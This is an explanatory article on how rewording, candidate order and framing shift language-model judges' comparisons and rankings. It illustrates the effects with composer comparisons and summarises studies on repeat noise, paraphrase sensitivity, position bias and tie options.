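# How wording, order and framing change language models' rankings of people, works and achievements

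## What it means for a model's comparison to be unstable

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a question. People use chatbots built on these models to look up facts and to get verdicts, such as which of two novels is better, who was the best player of a sport, or which president did the most good. A model asked for a verdict is called a judge, and the people, works or achievements it compares are called candidates. The judge's verdict is unstable if the winner changes even though nothing relevant to the decision has.

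Deciding what matters takes some care. One question is enough to show why: "Who was the greater composer, Bach or Mozart?"

### Equivalent questions and different ones

A user could also ask, "Of these two composers, who was greater, Bach or Mozart?" This is a paraphrase, a rewording that asks for the same decision on the same candidates. The user could swap the names and ask about "Mozart or Bach", or reverse the question and ask who was the *lesser* composer. A judge that first picked Bach should pick him again after the paraphrase and after the swap. It should name Mozart as the lesser composer, because with two candidates and no ties, choosing the lesser one also settles who is greater. If any of these changes makes the judge rank Mozart above Bach, the judge is responding to the form of the question. For example, a preference for whichever name comes first is a position bias.

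Replacing "greater" with "more influential" or "more skilled" is a small edit, but it changes the criterion for the comparison, so the judge is making a different decision. The judge may rank Bach higher on one criterion and Mozart higher on another without contradiction.

Rankings of composers by vote and by number of performances show how much the result can depend on the criterion. For BBC Music Magazine's *JS Bach is the greatest composer of all time* (2019), 174 living composers each named the five they considered greatest, judging by originality, impact, craftsmanship and enjoyability. Bach came first and Mozart fourth, behind Stravinsky and Beethoven. *Classical music in 2025*, a yearly count by the classical listings website Bachtrack, has Beethoven as the most performed composer in concerts, followed by Mozart and then Bach. The two rankings put Bach and Mozart in opposite orders,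 but neither is mistaken, because they use different criteria.

Park, Nam and Park (2019), in *Quantifying Novelty and Influence, and the Patterns of Paradigm Shifts*, computed novelty and influence from the scores of 900 piano works by 19 composers. They treated each piece as a sequence of chords and measured its novelty by how unexpected its chord changes were, on average, given earlier works. They measured a composer's influence on a later piece by how much less probable that piece became when the composer's works were excluded from its possible sources. Beethoven ranked in the lower half for novelty, and Park and colleagues concluded that novelty alone does not make a composer "the greatest". A judge that ranked Beethoven near the top for greatness and well down for novelty might be correctly distinguishing between the two criteria.

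In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a more general test. They study judges that decide whether a scientific claim overreaches its evidence, and they sort edits to the claim by whether they change the correct verdict. That depends on the criterion. Making a sentence more formal should affect a judgment of its tone but not of its evidence. The size of the edit is no guide, since changing two words can change the correct verdict and rewriting a paragraph can leave it the same. Chen and colleagues hold the criterion fixed and edit the text being judged, but the same test works for edits to the question.

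Some rewordings are hard to classify as equivalent or not. "Greatest" has no settled meaning, and a writer in The National, a newspaper, wondered whether greatness in music was influence or originality, noting that listeners already thought Bach's music old-fashioned late in his career. "Who was the better composer?" might therefore be a paraphrase of "Who was the greater composer?", or it might shift the question towards craft. Anyone testing a judge has to decide which rewordings count as equivalent, preferably before seeing the answers.

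### Ratings, pairs and lists

In a pairwise comparison, such as the question about Bach and Mozart, the model chooses between two candidates. In a rating, it scores one candidate on a fixed scale ("How great a composer was Bach, from 0 to 100?"). In a listwise ranking, it puts three or more candidates in order in a single answer.

Rating takes one question per candidate, but the judge has to apply the scale the same way each time, often with no reference point. Asking for a ranked list is quicker still. However, *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that models' answers shift with the order of presentation, the length of the list and the framing of the prompt, which makes long rankings fragile. Comparing pairs takes more questions, but each one is simple.

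Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, had six models estimate how hard the questions on two medical licensing exams were, once by rating them from 0 to 100 and once by picking the harder of two. The researchers checked the results against real examinees' performance. Pairwise judgments tracked the true difficulty better in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The best judge's rank correlation with true difficulty, where 1 would be a perfect match, was .424 with pairs and .349 with ratings on one exam, and .439 and .411 on the other. *Who can we trust?* (2026), a study of panels of model judges, also describes pairwise verdicts as generally more stable than scores and closer to human judgment. Exam difficulty is very different from musical greatness, but the reason for the advantage probably carries over, which is that a judge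 comparing two items does not need to know what a score of 70 means.

### From pairs to a ranking

The simplest way to turn pairwise verdicts into a ranking is to count wins, which works well when every candidate meets every other equally often. Suppose instead that a judge compares Bach with Mozart four times and picks Bach three times, then compares Mozart with Telemann four times and picks Mozart three times. Mozart has four wins, Bach three and Telemann one, so Mozart ranks first, although the judge usually preferred Bach to him.

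The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, deals with this by giving every candidate a strength score *s* and linking the scores to the chance of a win:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Two candidates with equal scores each have a one-half chance of winning, and the higher-scoring candidate's chance rises towards 1 as the gap between the scores grows. In practice, the wins and losses are known, and a computer searches for the scores that make them most probable. In the example, a win rate of three in four corresponds to a gap of about 1.10. Setting Telemann at 0 puts Mozart at 1.10 and Bach at 2.20, which puts Bach back in first place. The formula also predicts that Bach should beat Telemann, a pairing the judge never saw, with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2.20)), or about 0.90.

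Bradley–Terry is attractive mainly because it can fill such gaps. The larger of the two exams in the study by Xiong and colleagues had 667 questions, which make 222,111 possible pairs, and each judge compared only 13,520 of them. According to earlier work that they cite, win rates and Bradley–Terry scores give almost the same ranking when all the pairs are available, and Bradley–Terry is slightly better when some are missing. Among related models, *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) mentions the Elo system, familiar from chess, which updates the scores after each comparison, and the Davidson model, which allows ties.

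All of these methods place the candidates on a single scale from weak to strong, but a judge's verdicts may not be consistent with any single ranking. If a judge prefers Bach to Mozart, Mozart to Beethoven, and Beethoven to Bach, its verdicts form a cycle, and no ranking of the three agrees with all of them. The Bradley–Terry model will still produce scores, in this case three equal ones, so a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell the cycle from a three-way tie.

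As a baseline, a judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all trios. Pokharel and colleagues counted cycles when three small open models ranked households in need of housing and patients in an emergency department. The share of trios in a cycle stayed roughly constant however long the list was. If the verdicts had followed a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced candidates, cycles would have become rare as the list grew, because most trios in a long list contain candidates that are far apart.

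Those models had seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading ones. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) cites evidence that cycles are associated with smaller models and with complex or subjective tasks, and comparing composers is subjective. A vague criterion such as "greatest" may also cause cycles if it leads the judge to weigh counterpoint in one pair and emotional force in the next.

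Researchers often compare two complete rankings using Kendall's tau. This is the number of pairs of names that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1, exactly reversed ones score −1, and unrelated ones score around 0.

The 2019 composers' poll placed Bach, Stravinsky, Beethoven and Mozart in that order. A later list, BBC Music Magazine's *We ranked the 31 greatest composers of all time*, has them as Bach, Beethoven, Mozart, Stravinsky. Four names make six pairs, and the two rankings agree on four of these, since both put Bach ahead of the other three and Beethoven ahead of Mozart. They disagree on whether Stravinsky ranks above Beethoven and Mozart. Tau is therefore (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. Bachtrack's concert figures put Beethoven first, then Mozart, Bach and Stravinsky, who is outside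 the top ten. This order agrees with the 2019 poll on only two of the six pairs, so tau falls to −0.33. The measure is coarse with so few names, because swapping two neighbours changes tau by 0.33.

### Stability, agreement and correctness

Model judges began as a tool for grading text. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) traces the practice to 2023 and to MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two projects for comparing chatbots' answers. Reading thousands of answers is slow and expensive for people, and other developers soon adopted the method. It is now also common in commercial products.

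Researchers can usually check a model's judgments of this kind of text against reference labels. MT-Bench includes 2,391 comparisons by human experts, and JudgeBench, another test set, has 350 items labeled for objective correctness. Even these labels have weaknesses. Chen and colleagues reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench with simple predictors that used only surface features of the answers. There are no such labels for whether Bach was greater than Mozart. A poll records its voters' opinions, and a count of performances can show who was performed most, but not who was greatest.

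A model's verdict can be stable, or shared by other models, without being correct. Stability means that a judge gives the same answer to the same question and to equivalent versions of it. Agreement means that different models give the same answer. Correctness means that the answer is true, or at least matches whatever standard the question calls for.

A judge can easily be stable without being correct. One that always chose the name that comes first in the alphabet would be perfectly consistent but useless. Of the 21 models that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B had a repeat reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, but it also had the strongest position bias and the third-lowest agreement with the correct labels on JudgeBench. Verdicts that stay the same in both orders can also be wrong. In the exam study by Xiong and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B gave the same verdict in both orders on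 82.2% of the pairs from one exam. It was right on 53.7% of those pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Chen and colleagues found a related failure in seven judges. With the judges set to a comparable level of steadiness, the verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of the edits that should not have changed it, but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. Testing a ranking of people only by rewording the question can therefore mislead. A judge that answers "Bach" to every rewording looks stable, but if it also answers "Bach" when the question is who was performed most in 2025, its answer no longer depends on the criterion.

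Agreement between models is weaker evidence for a ranking when the models have learned from much the same text, because they can share the same mistakes. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, three model judges ranked three ways of setting up a legal reasoning task identically on every criterion. Human annotators produced the same overall order, but case by case, the judges' scores were closer to each other's than to the humans'. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared the verdicts of four model judges with those of independent clinicians on whether a medical AI had responded appropriately when it lacked key facts. On a sample of 50 items, the stricter clinician approved 52% of the responses, and the four models' approval rates were 14 to 32 percentage points higher.

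The gap there is measured against one clinician's opinion of 50 responses, so it is better evidence that the models share a tendency to rate leniently than that their ratings are wrong. Adding models to the panel did not narrow the gap.

### Repeat noise

A model's answer can also change when the question stays the same. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. A judge can therefore pick Bach, then pick Mozart when given the identical question again. This variation is repeat noise. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Some noise remained in their own tests, all run at temperature 0, where average repeat reliability was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench.

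Noise in single verdicts can make the whole ranking change from run to run, and counting cycles will not reveal this. Pokharel and colleagues give the example of a method that shuffles the candidates at random and then answers every pair according to the shuffled order. It never produces a cycle, yet it gives a new ranking on every run. Among the three models they tested, Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen had the most repeatable ranking on all four, even though it had the most cycles on three.

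Repeat noise also makes any simple test overstate the effect of wording. Suppose a tester rewords a question about 100 pairs of composers and the winner changes in 9 pairs. If the winner also changes in 6 pairs when the tester repeats the original question word for word, most of those 9 changes would probably have happened without the rewording.

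## Rewording the instruction

A tester can separate the effect of a rewording from repeat noise with a simple subtraction:

effect of wording = agreement across wordings − agreement on an exact repeat

Both terms are shares between 0 and 1. For the 100 pairs of composers, the effect is 0.91 − 0.94, or −0.03. A negative number means that rewording the question lowers agreement more than asking it again does.

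### How much agreement a rewording costs

A 2026 benchmark applies this measure to 25 judges from eight companies. Its 880 items come from collections that human annotators had already labelled, and they cover four tasks. On 250 items, the judge says whether a statement is factually correct. On another 250, it rates the coherence of a text from 1 to 5. The rest are pairwise comparisons, in which the judge picks the passage more relevant to a search query (250 items) or the better of two chatbot responses (130 items).

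For each task, the researchers wrote five instructions meant to be equivalent. In one, for example, they asked which response was "better", and in another they told the judge to pick the "stronger" one. They gave the judge each item under two of the five wordings, and also repeated an instruction unchanged. They ran all but one of the judges at temperature 0 and showed every pair in both orders.

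Take Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It gave a text the same coherence rating under both wordings 79.2% of the time, and the same rating on an exact repeat 99.8% of the time. The effect of wording is therefore 0.792 − 0.998, or −0.206. On factual correctness it is much smaller, at 0.956 − 1.000, or −0.044. The averages across judges follow the same pattern:

| Task | Possible answers | Judges counted | Average loss of agreement |
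|---|---|---|---|
| Rating coherence | 1 to 5 | 19 | 0.181 |
| Checking a statement | Yes or no | 24 | 0.057 |
| Choosing the better response | One of two | 20 | 0.045 |
| Choosing the more relevant passage | One of two | 24 | 0.034 |

All four losses are statistically distinguishable from zero. That test is easy to pass, because any rewording that shifts a judge's answers even slightly will produce some loss. The researchers therefore tested whether each loss was clearly bigger than 0.02, the smallest loss they thought would matter in practice, although they chose that figure after seeing the first judge's results.

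All four losses would pass if the 25 judges counted as independent evidence. But seven come from Alibaba, and models with similar training tend to share weaknesses. Grouping the judges by company makes the margins of error roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times as wide. The losses for coherence and factual correctness still pass. The loss for choosing the better response is about two standard errors above 0.02, which falls just short after correcting for four tests, and the loss for relevance is only 1.4 standard errors above. So rewording does affect pairwise choices, but it's unclear from this benchmark whether the average effect is large enough to matter.

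The averages also hide big differences between judges. In choosing the better response, Gemma 4 31B lost 0.004 and Llama 4 Scout lost 0.131. Size does not explain these differences, since among three Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the larger ones were not consistently more stable. Age does not explain them either. Of the 16 judges with usable results on every task, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most stable and Llama 4 Scout the least, and both are fairly recent. Most of the judges were small or mid-sized and none came from OpenAI, so the benchmark is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

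### Why ratings lose more than choices

A judge has more ways to contradict itself with five possible answers than with two. To measure this effect, the researchers merged the coherence ratings into "high" (4 or 5) and "low" (1 to 3) and recalculated. The average loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, only about 1.3 times the loss for factual correctness. Most of the extra instability therefore came from the number of possible ratings, and most disagreements on the full scale were by a single point.

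This gives pairwise questions an advantage, but part of it is only apparent. Suppose a new wording weakens a judge's preference for Bach over Mozart from strong to slight. The judge still answers "Bach" when asked to choose between them, so it looks consistent. If asked to score Bach from 0 to 100, it might give 88 instead of 95, which would reveal the change.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found signs of this masking. They had five models judge dialogues, answers and summaries, each under an original instruction and four paraphrases. Judges gave identical answers more often on yes-or-no tasks than on scales, as expected when only two answers are available. The researchers then corrected for chance agreement using kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. On that measure the yes-or-no tasks scored slightly lower, at 0.21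 against 0.28 for the scales. The comparison is rough because the two groups of tasks also differed in subject, but it is a reason not to assume that a model has a settled judgment because it keeps picking the same winner.

### How a noisy judge can look stable

Subtracting repeat noise can give a model a low loss even if its ratings often change under the same instruction. On coherence, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same rating under two wordings 66.8% of the time, and one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash did so 62.8% of the time, so a user would find them about equally unreliable. But Llama always repeated its rating when the instruction stayed the same, so its loss is 0.332, the largest in the benchmark. DeepSeek repeated its rating only 63.0% of the time, so its loss is 0.002. Its ratings already varied so much that rewording the instruction added almost no further variation.

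The same thing happens with two composers. A judge might pick Bach over Mozart 60% of the time under one wording and 40% of the time under another, so its usual winner changes from Bach to Mozart. Two answers under different wordings match with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.48. Two answers under the same wording match with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. The measured effect is the difference, only −0.04. A judge that always picked Bach under the first wording and always picked Mozart under the second would score −1, the worst possible result, although its usual winner would have changed in the same way.

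For this reason, the researchers drew no conclusions from any combination of judge and task where agreement on exact repeats was below 0.90, which removed 11 of the 98 combinations. They also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent harness, software that lets a model carry out longer jobs, and gave it the items in batches of fifty. Its repeat agreement on coherence dropped from 0.998 to 0.684, making it a less dependable judge, but its apparent loss from rewording also shrank, from 0.206 to 0.124, which made it look less sensitive to wording.

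Noise on that scale is common in ordinary use, because people seldom use chatbots at temperature 0. When Subasic and colleagues repeated identical prompts at close to that setting, agreement (kappa) was 0.89, but at a temperature of 0.7 it was 0.39. Their two overall figures for reworded prompts were 0.40 and 0.24, so raising the temperature reduced agreement about as much as rewording did, or nearly as much, depending on which figure is used. Reports of a wording effect should also give the agreement between repeats of the same prompt.

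### Mistakes in testing for wording

The benchmark's first version had defects that would be easy to repeat in a test about composers or presidents. In the pairwise tasks, the correct candidate always came first. A judge that always answered "A" therefore looked perfectly consistent, and most judges got a perfect score. Presenting each pair in both orders fixed this.

Another defect was in the instructions. Most of them were questions about whether a statement was correct, but one was about whether it contained errors, which reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no". A judge that answered both kinds of question correctly was therefore counted as contradicting itself. The apparent rate of contradiction was almost the same for every model, which suggested a fault in the test.

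The first version also used only three judges, all from Anthropic. They behaved alike, and the researchers concluded that the task mattered more than the choice of judge. With 25 judges, the task and the choice of judge mattered about equally, and the researchers withdrew the claim.

One remaining weakness of the new version is that nobody independently checked whether the two instructions in each of its 40 pairs mean the same thing. Subasic and colleagues had three annotators rate how far the two prompts in each of their pairs described the same task, and the average was 76 out of 100. That is high, but small differences in meaning could still account for some of the "wording" effect.

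### Close calls and kinds of rewording

Rewording changes a judge's verdict most often when the judge has little preference to begin with. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts and then repeated the comparison unchanged at temperature 0. Counting ties as a possible result, 21.2% of the outcomes changed. The outcome changed in 43.4% of the comparisons originally called a tie and in about 5% of those with a clear favourite.

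Yorke also rewrote the instructions to put accuracy first. This changed 26.9% of the outcomes, 6.7 percentage points more than expected from reruns alone. Some of those changes may be correct, since putting accuracy first changes the criterion. Surprisingly, the overall score for the two models moved by only half a point, because the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) also found reversals between evenly matched candidates. He gave two small OpenAI models ten pairs of responses, chosen for their similar quality, and had each model judge every pair 20 times under each of two equivalent instructions. The majority verdict differed between the instructions in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and pair. Taking a majority removes much but not all of the noise between repeated runs, and 20 combinations are too few to estimate the reversal rate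 precisely.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models generally changed their labels more between prompts on texts where at least one of three human coders disagreed than on texts where all three agreed. The strength of this pattern varied from model to model.

The size of the shift also depends on the kind of rewording. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), restructuring the clauses of a prompt about investors moved a model's annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to the other phrasings. Turning verbs into nouns moved them by 16.5 points from the original. Using synonyms moved them by about 3 points, which could easily be chance. A tester who only replaces "greater" with a near-synonym could therefore miss most of the instability.

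Subasic and colleagues scored how close their prompts were in meaning and found that closer pairs did not produce more consistent verdicts. No single wording matched human ratings best on all three datasets where they could check.

They also tested whether rewording could reorder a whole ranking. One judge scored four models under five wordings, and they compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau. For one kind of dialogue, the order never changed. For answers to factual questions, the average tau was only 0.18, and the model in first place changed under three of the four paraphrases. Individual scores for correctness had been more stable than those for most of the subjective tasks, so stable scores do not guarantee a stable ranking, particularly if the candidates are close together.

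### Instability that comes from the marking

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid marking rather than from a model's opinions. Different wordings of a question encourage a model to write its answer in different forms, and the marking software may not recognize a correct answer in some of them.

One study tested seven models on six benchmarks of questions with known answers, using 12 wordings for each, and marked the answers in two ways where possible. The first was conventional automatic marking, which extracts an answer in a fixed format or checks which listed option the model gives the highest probability. The second was to show another model the question, the correct answer and the response, and ask whether the response was right.

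On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the 12 wordings under automatic marking, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The standard deviation fell to 0.005 when a model marked the answers. The ranking of models also changed less between wordings. When Hua and colleagues ranked four open models under every wording, the average correlation between the rankings rose from 0.31 with automatic marking to 0.92 with a model as the marker.

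That is their most striking result, and the improvement was smaller on other tests. For the same four models, the figure rose from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. On MATH, where the marking software could already recognize equivalent formulas, it was about 0.96 either way, which supports the argument that good marking is what matters.

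Human annotators then marked a sample of the answers. For 27% of the questions, the model was right under some of the 12 wordings and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, the figure was 48%. So better marking removes much of the apparent sensitivity to wording, but some of it is real.

Unreadable replies cannot account for the losses on coherence in the 880-item benchmark, where the judge only had to give a number from 1 to 5 and fewer than 1% of each judge's replies were unreadable. But they could explain much of Claude Sonnet 4.5's apparent loss of 0.158 on relevance when the instruction changed, because 33% of its replies were unreadable under one set of wordings and 12% under the other. Two of the relevance instructions did not tell the judge to answer with a single letter and nothing else. The researchers attributed the loss largely to format and left it out of their comparisons.

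Another difference is that Hua and colleagues asked questions with correct answers, and a model that knows the answer can reach it from any reasonable wording. "Who was the greater composer?" has no correct answer, so the stability they found may not extend to it.

### People are sensitive to wording too

Survey researchers have long known that the phrasing of a question affects people's replies. To test whether models are more sensitive to phrasing than people are, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave the same altered instructions to people and to five open models. The tasks in the human study were rating how offensive a text was and naming the emotion in it. The changes ranged from a different conjunction to a new set of labels.

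For each change, they measured how far the distribution of answers shifted from the one under the original instruction, with 0 meaning no shift. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. The higher average for people may reflect chance variation rather than greater sensitivity, because each text had only ten human answers per instruction, compared with 100 from each model. Even the change of conjunction scored 0.31 for people on the offensiveness task.

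People's scores depended little on which change was made, with a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.14 for models. On the offensiveness task, Mixtral 8x7B scored 0.48 when Li and colleagues reversed the order of the labels and 0.10 when they used a new conjunction. People scored 0.32 and 0.31, respectively.

Statistical tests showed that new labels also shifted people's answers on both tasks, that reversing the labels shifted them on the offensiveness task, and that telling people to be careful shifted them on the emotion task. The instruction to be careful barely affected the models.

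Subasic and colleagues compared people and models on the same paraphrased instructions. They collected ratings for 650 items from ten annotators, and kappa across the wordings averaged 0.80, compared with the models' two overall figures of 0.40 and 0.24. An earlier study they cite found that paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between human annotators from 0.81 to 0.72. These results suggest that people respond to wording, but that paraphrases that leave the labels unchanged affect them much less than they affect models.

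### From texts to people and achievements

In all of the judging experiments above, the prompt included the text being judged. A question about Bach and Mozart supplies only two names, and the model has to rely on what it learned in training for everything else. The average loss of 0.045 comes from choices between two responses, so the figure for choices between two composers could be higher or lower. A model has probably seen many comparisons of famous composers and may give the same answer however the question is phrased. But "greater" is vaguer than "more relevant to this query", and a new phrasing could lead the model to draw on different parts of a composer's reputation.

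The link between rewording effects and close calls is more likely to carry over than any particular number. If it does, a paraphrase should change the winner between Bach and Mozart more often than between Bach and Telemann. A tester can check this by asking about each pair several times in each wording, then comparing the wordings separately for close and lopsided pairs.

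## The order in which candidates are named

In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o mini about a son who builds Lego castles from instructions and a daughter who designs Lego gardens, and asked which child was smarter. The model picked whichever child was listed as option (a).

They asked only once in each order, so the change could be repeat noise. Measuring the effect of order takes many pairs.

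### The swap test

The tester asks "Who was the greater composer, Bach or Mozart?" and then, in a fresh conversation, the same question with "Mozart or Bach". If the judge has to pick one of them, there are four possible outcomes:

| "Bach or Mozart?" | "Mozart or Bach?" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | Bach | Stable win for Bach |
| Mozart | Mozart | Stable win for Mozart |
| Bach | Mozart | First place wins both times |
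| Mozart | Bach | Second place wins both times |

The last two rows are flips. If F is the share of pairs in which first place wins both times, and S is the share in which second place does, then:

flip rate = F + S

share of answers that pick the first candidate = 0.5 + (F − S) / 2

A stable pair has no effect on the second figure, because its winner is named first once and second once. Flips in opposite directions cancel out. A judge with F and S both at 20% flips on 40% of pairs but picks the first candidate exactly half the time, so a tester who only counts wins for the first name would miss the flips.

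*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeats political science studies using model judgments. In one study, swapping the order of the two statements changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs, and the model leaned towards the second statement. In another, swapping changed the winner in 8.5% of pairs, but the model had almost no lean towards either position.

Random variation between runs explains little of this, since the model picked the same winner 98.6% of the time when the request was identical. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) made the same check on four small open models in *Will the Judge Flip?*. Repeating the comparisons for 100 pairs in the same order changed none of the verdicts, while swapping the order changed between 19 and 47, depending on the model.

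### How often the winner changes

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) applied the swap test to summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. Four models summarized each article, which gave six pairs per article and 1,200 in all. Four judges then compared every pair in both orders and had to choose a winner. The researchers also varied whether the article came before or after the two summaries.

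| Judge | Layout | First place wins both times | Second place wins both times | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Article first | 10.7% | 17.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Summaries first | 10.2% | 35.8% | 45.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | Article first | 15.4% | 11.7% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | Summaries first | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Article first | 19.3% | 5.9% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Summaries first | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% |
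| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Article first | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Summaries first | 7.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% |

The flip rates range from 24% to 53%. For the two judges that reason before answering, 11% to 15% of individual verdicts changed between runs of identical prompts, but each judge's overall flip rate changed by at most 5.7 percentage points.

These rates are high partly because the summaries were hard to tell apart. Judges had favoured longer summaries, so the researchers kept every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, which removed one of the main differences between them. On ordinary chatbot answers, Norman and colleagues found that the median flip rate across 16 judges was 9% for MT-Bench and 17% for the harder JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the strongest models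 in the test, flipped less on the harder set. Norman and colleagues had switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so the rates in normal use may differ.

A flip rate of 9% may have little effect on a ranking built from many pairs. In *JEV versus LLMs*, the scores calculated from one order correlated at 0.982 with those from the other.

### The favoured place varies

In seven of the table's eight rows, the favoured position is next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favoured the first summary when the article came just before it, and the second when the article came just after it. A question about Bach and Mozart contains no article, so this pattern doesn't predict which name would benefit.

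In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a question because their prompts contained only two names. They asked five models which of two common American first names they preferred, using 50 wordings and both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the name listed first 82% of the time. By the formula above, F − S is 64%, so its choice must have changed with the order in at least 64% of the comparisons. The other four models picked the name listed first between 51% and 57% of the time.

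Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes favours the candidate named second. On a set of summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), position affected 908 of its results, and in 794 of those, whichever summary came second won in both orders. GPT-5.4's bias varies in strength between tasks. It had the fourth-strongest position bias of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, but in *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot replies containing advertising, it was the only one of eight judges with no clear preference for either position. A tester therefore needs to run the swap test on the actual question, because a model's bias on another task may differ in strength or even direction.

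Order can also affect moral judgments of people. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o gave significantly different evaluations depending on whether a scenario mentioned the man or the woman first, while human participants did not. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) lists order among the cues that might mislead models on factual comparisons, such as which of two cities has more people.

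### Allowing the judge to answer "equal"

If judges rely on position when they can't separate two candidates, letting them declare a tie should reduce the effect of order. Zarei and colleagues repeated their comparisons with "equal" as a third answer. They counted a pair as stable only if the judge named the same winner in both orders or answered "equal" in both, so answering "equal" in only one order counted as disagreement.

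Flips became less common in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, but total disagreement rose in six. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's flip rate fell from 27.1% to 12.8%, but on another 26.4% of pairs it answered "equal" in one order and named a winner in the other, bringing total disagreement to 39.2%.

DeepSeek-V3.1 used the new answer on only one of its 2,400 pairs, but its flip rate with the article first rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. Adding the option to the prompt therefore changed its choices between the two summaries. The researchers treat a change in flip rate as meaningful only if it is larger than what a small rewording or a repeat run might cause. Of the eight changes, only this increase and GPT-5-mini's decreases in the two layouts meet that standard.

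In a longer procedure, the judge first wrote an assessment of each summary on its own, then compared the two on four criteria, such as fluency and informativeness, with "equal" allowed. Total disagreement was 44% to 65% lower than when the judge compared them on the same criteria without the assessments or the "equal" option. But the same summary won in both orders in only 9% to 29% of these comparisons, and in more than half the judge answered "equal" both times. Much of the added stability came from these ties, and there were no human ratings to show whether they were right.

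### Strong candidates, weak candidates and the middle of three

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) found in *Fragile Preferences* that the position a model favours can depend on how good the candidates are. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose between résumés for four professions and between paint colours for a child's room. They sorted the résumés and colours into four levels of quality, then compared pairs from the same level in which neither candidate consistently won.

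Every model favoured the first option when both were at the top quality level and the second when both were at the bottom. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o-mini chose the first of two excellent résumés every time and the second of two weak ones every time. For colours, it chose the first of two ideal shades 98% of the time and the second of two harsh ones, onyx and obsidian, 79% of the time. The quality level at which the preference switched differed between models. With two résumés at the second-best level, Llama chose the first 83% of the time and GPT-4o-mini did so 23% of the time.

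With three candidates, the middle one sometimes had the advantage. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle colour from a set of plain whites, whichever shade was in that position. It also favoured the middle résumé at three of the four levels. At one level, Llama never chose the middle colour and split its choices evenly between the first and last.

Yin and colleagues suggest that a model compares each option with a typical standard, which exaggerates the merits of good options and the faults of poor ones. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain models' preference for options named in the middle.

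The names on the résumés also affected the choices. The researchers attached common names, chosen to avoid signalling differences in race, to different résumés. Claude 3 Haiku chose Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 direct comparisons. In the comparisons of three résumés, where each name should have won about 32 times, Christopher Taylor won 62 times and Nicole Harris 8. A tester can detect this effect by moving a name from one résumé to another, but can't do the same with real people such as Mozart and Bach, because their names can't be separated from their careers.

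The three models date from 2024 and are now old. Yin and colleagues repeated the colour test on Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model from 2025, and found the same pattern. The first of two ideal colours won 91% of the time, and the second of two harsh colours won 98% of the time. On MT-Bench, the same model had almost no overall preference for either position, at 0.8 percentage points from an even split. The colour pairs were deliberately close, so they show how strong the effect can be in a near-tie, not how strong it usually is.

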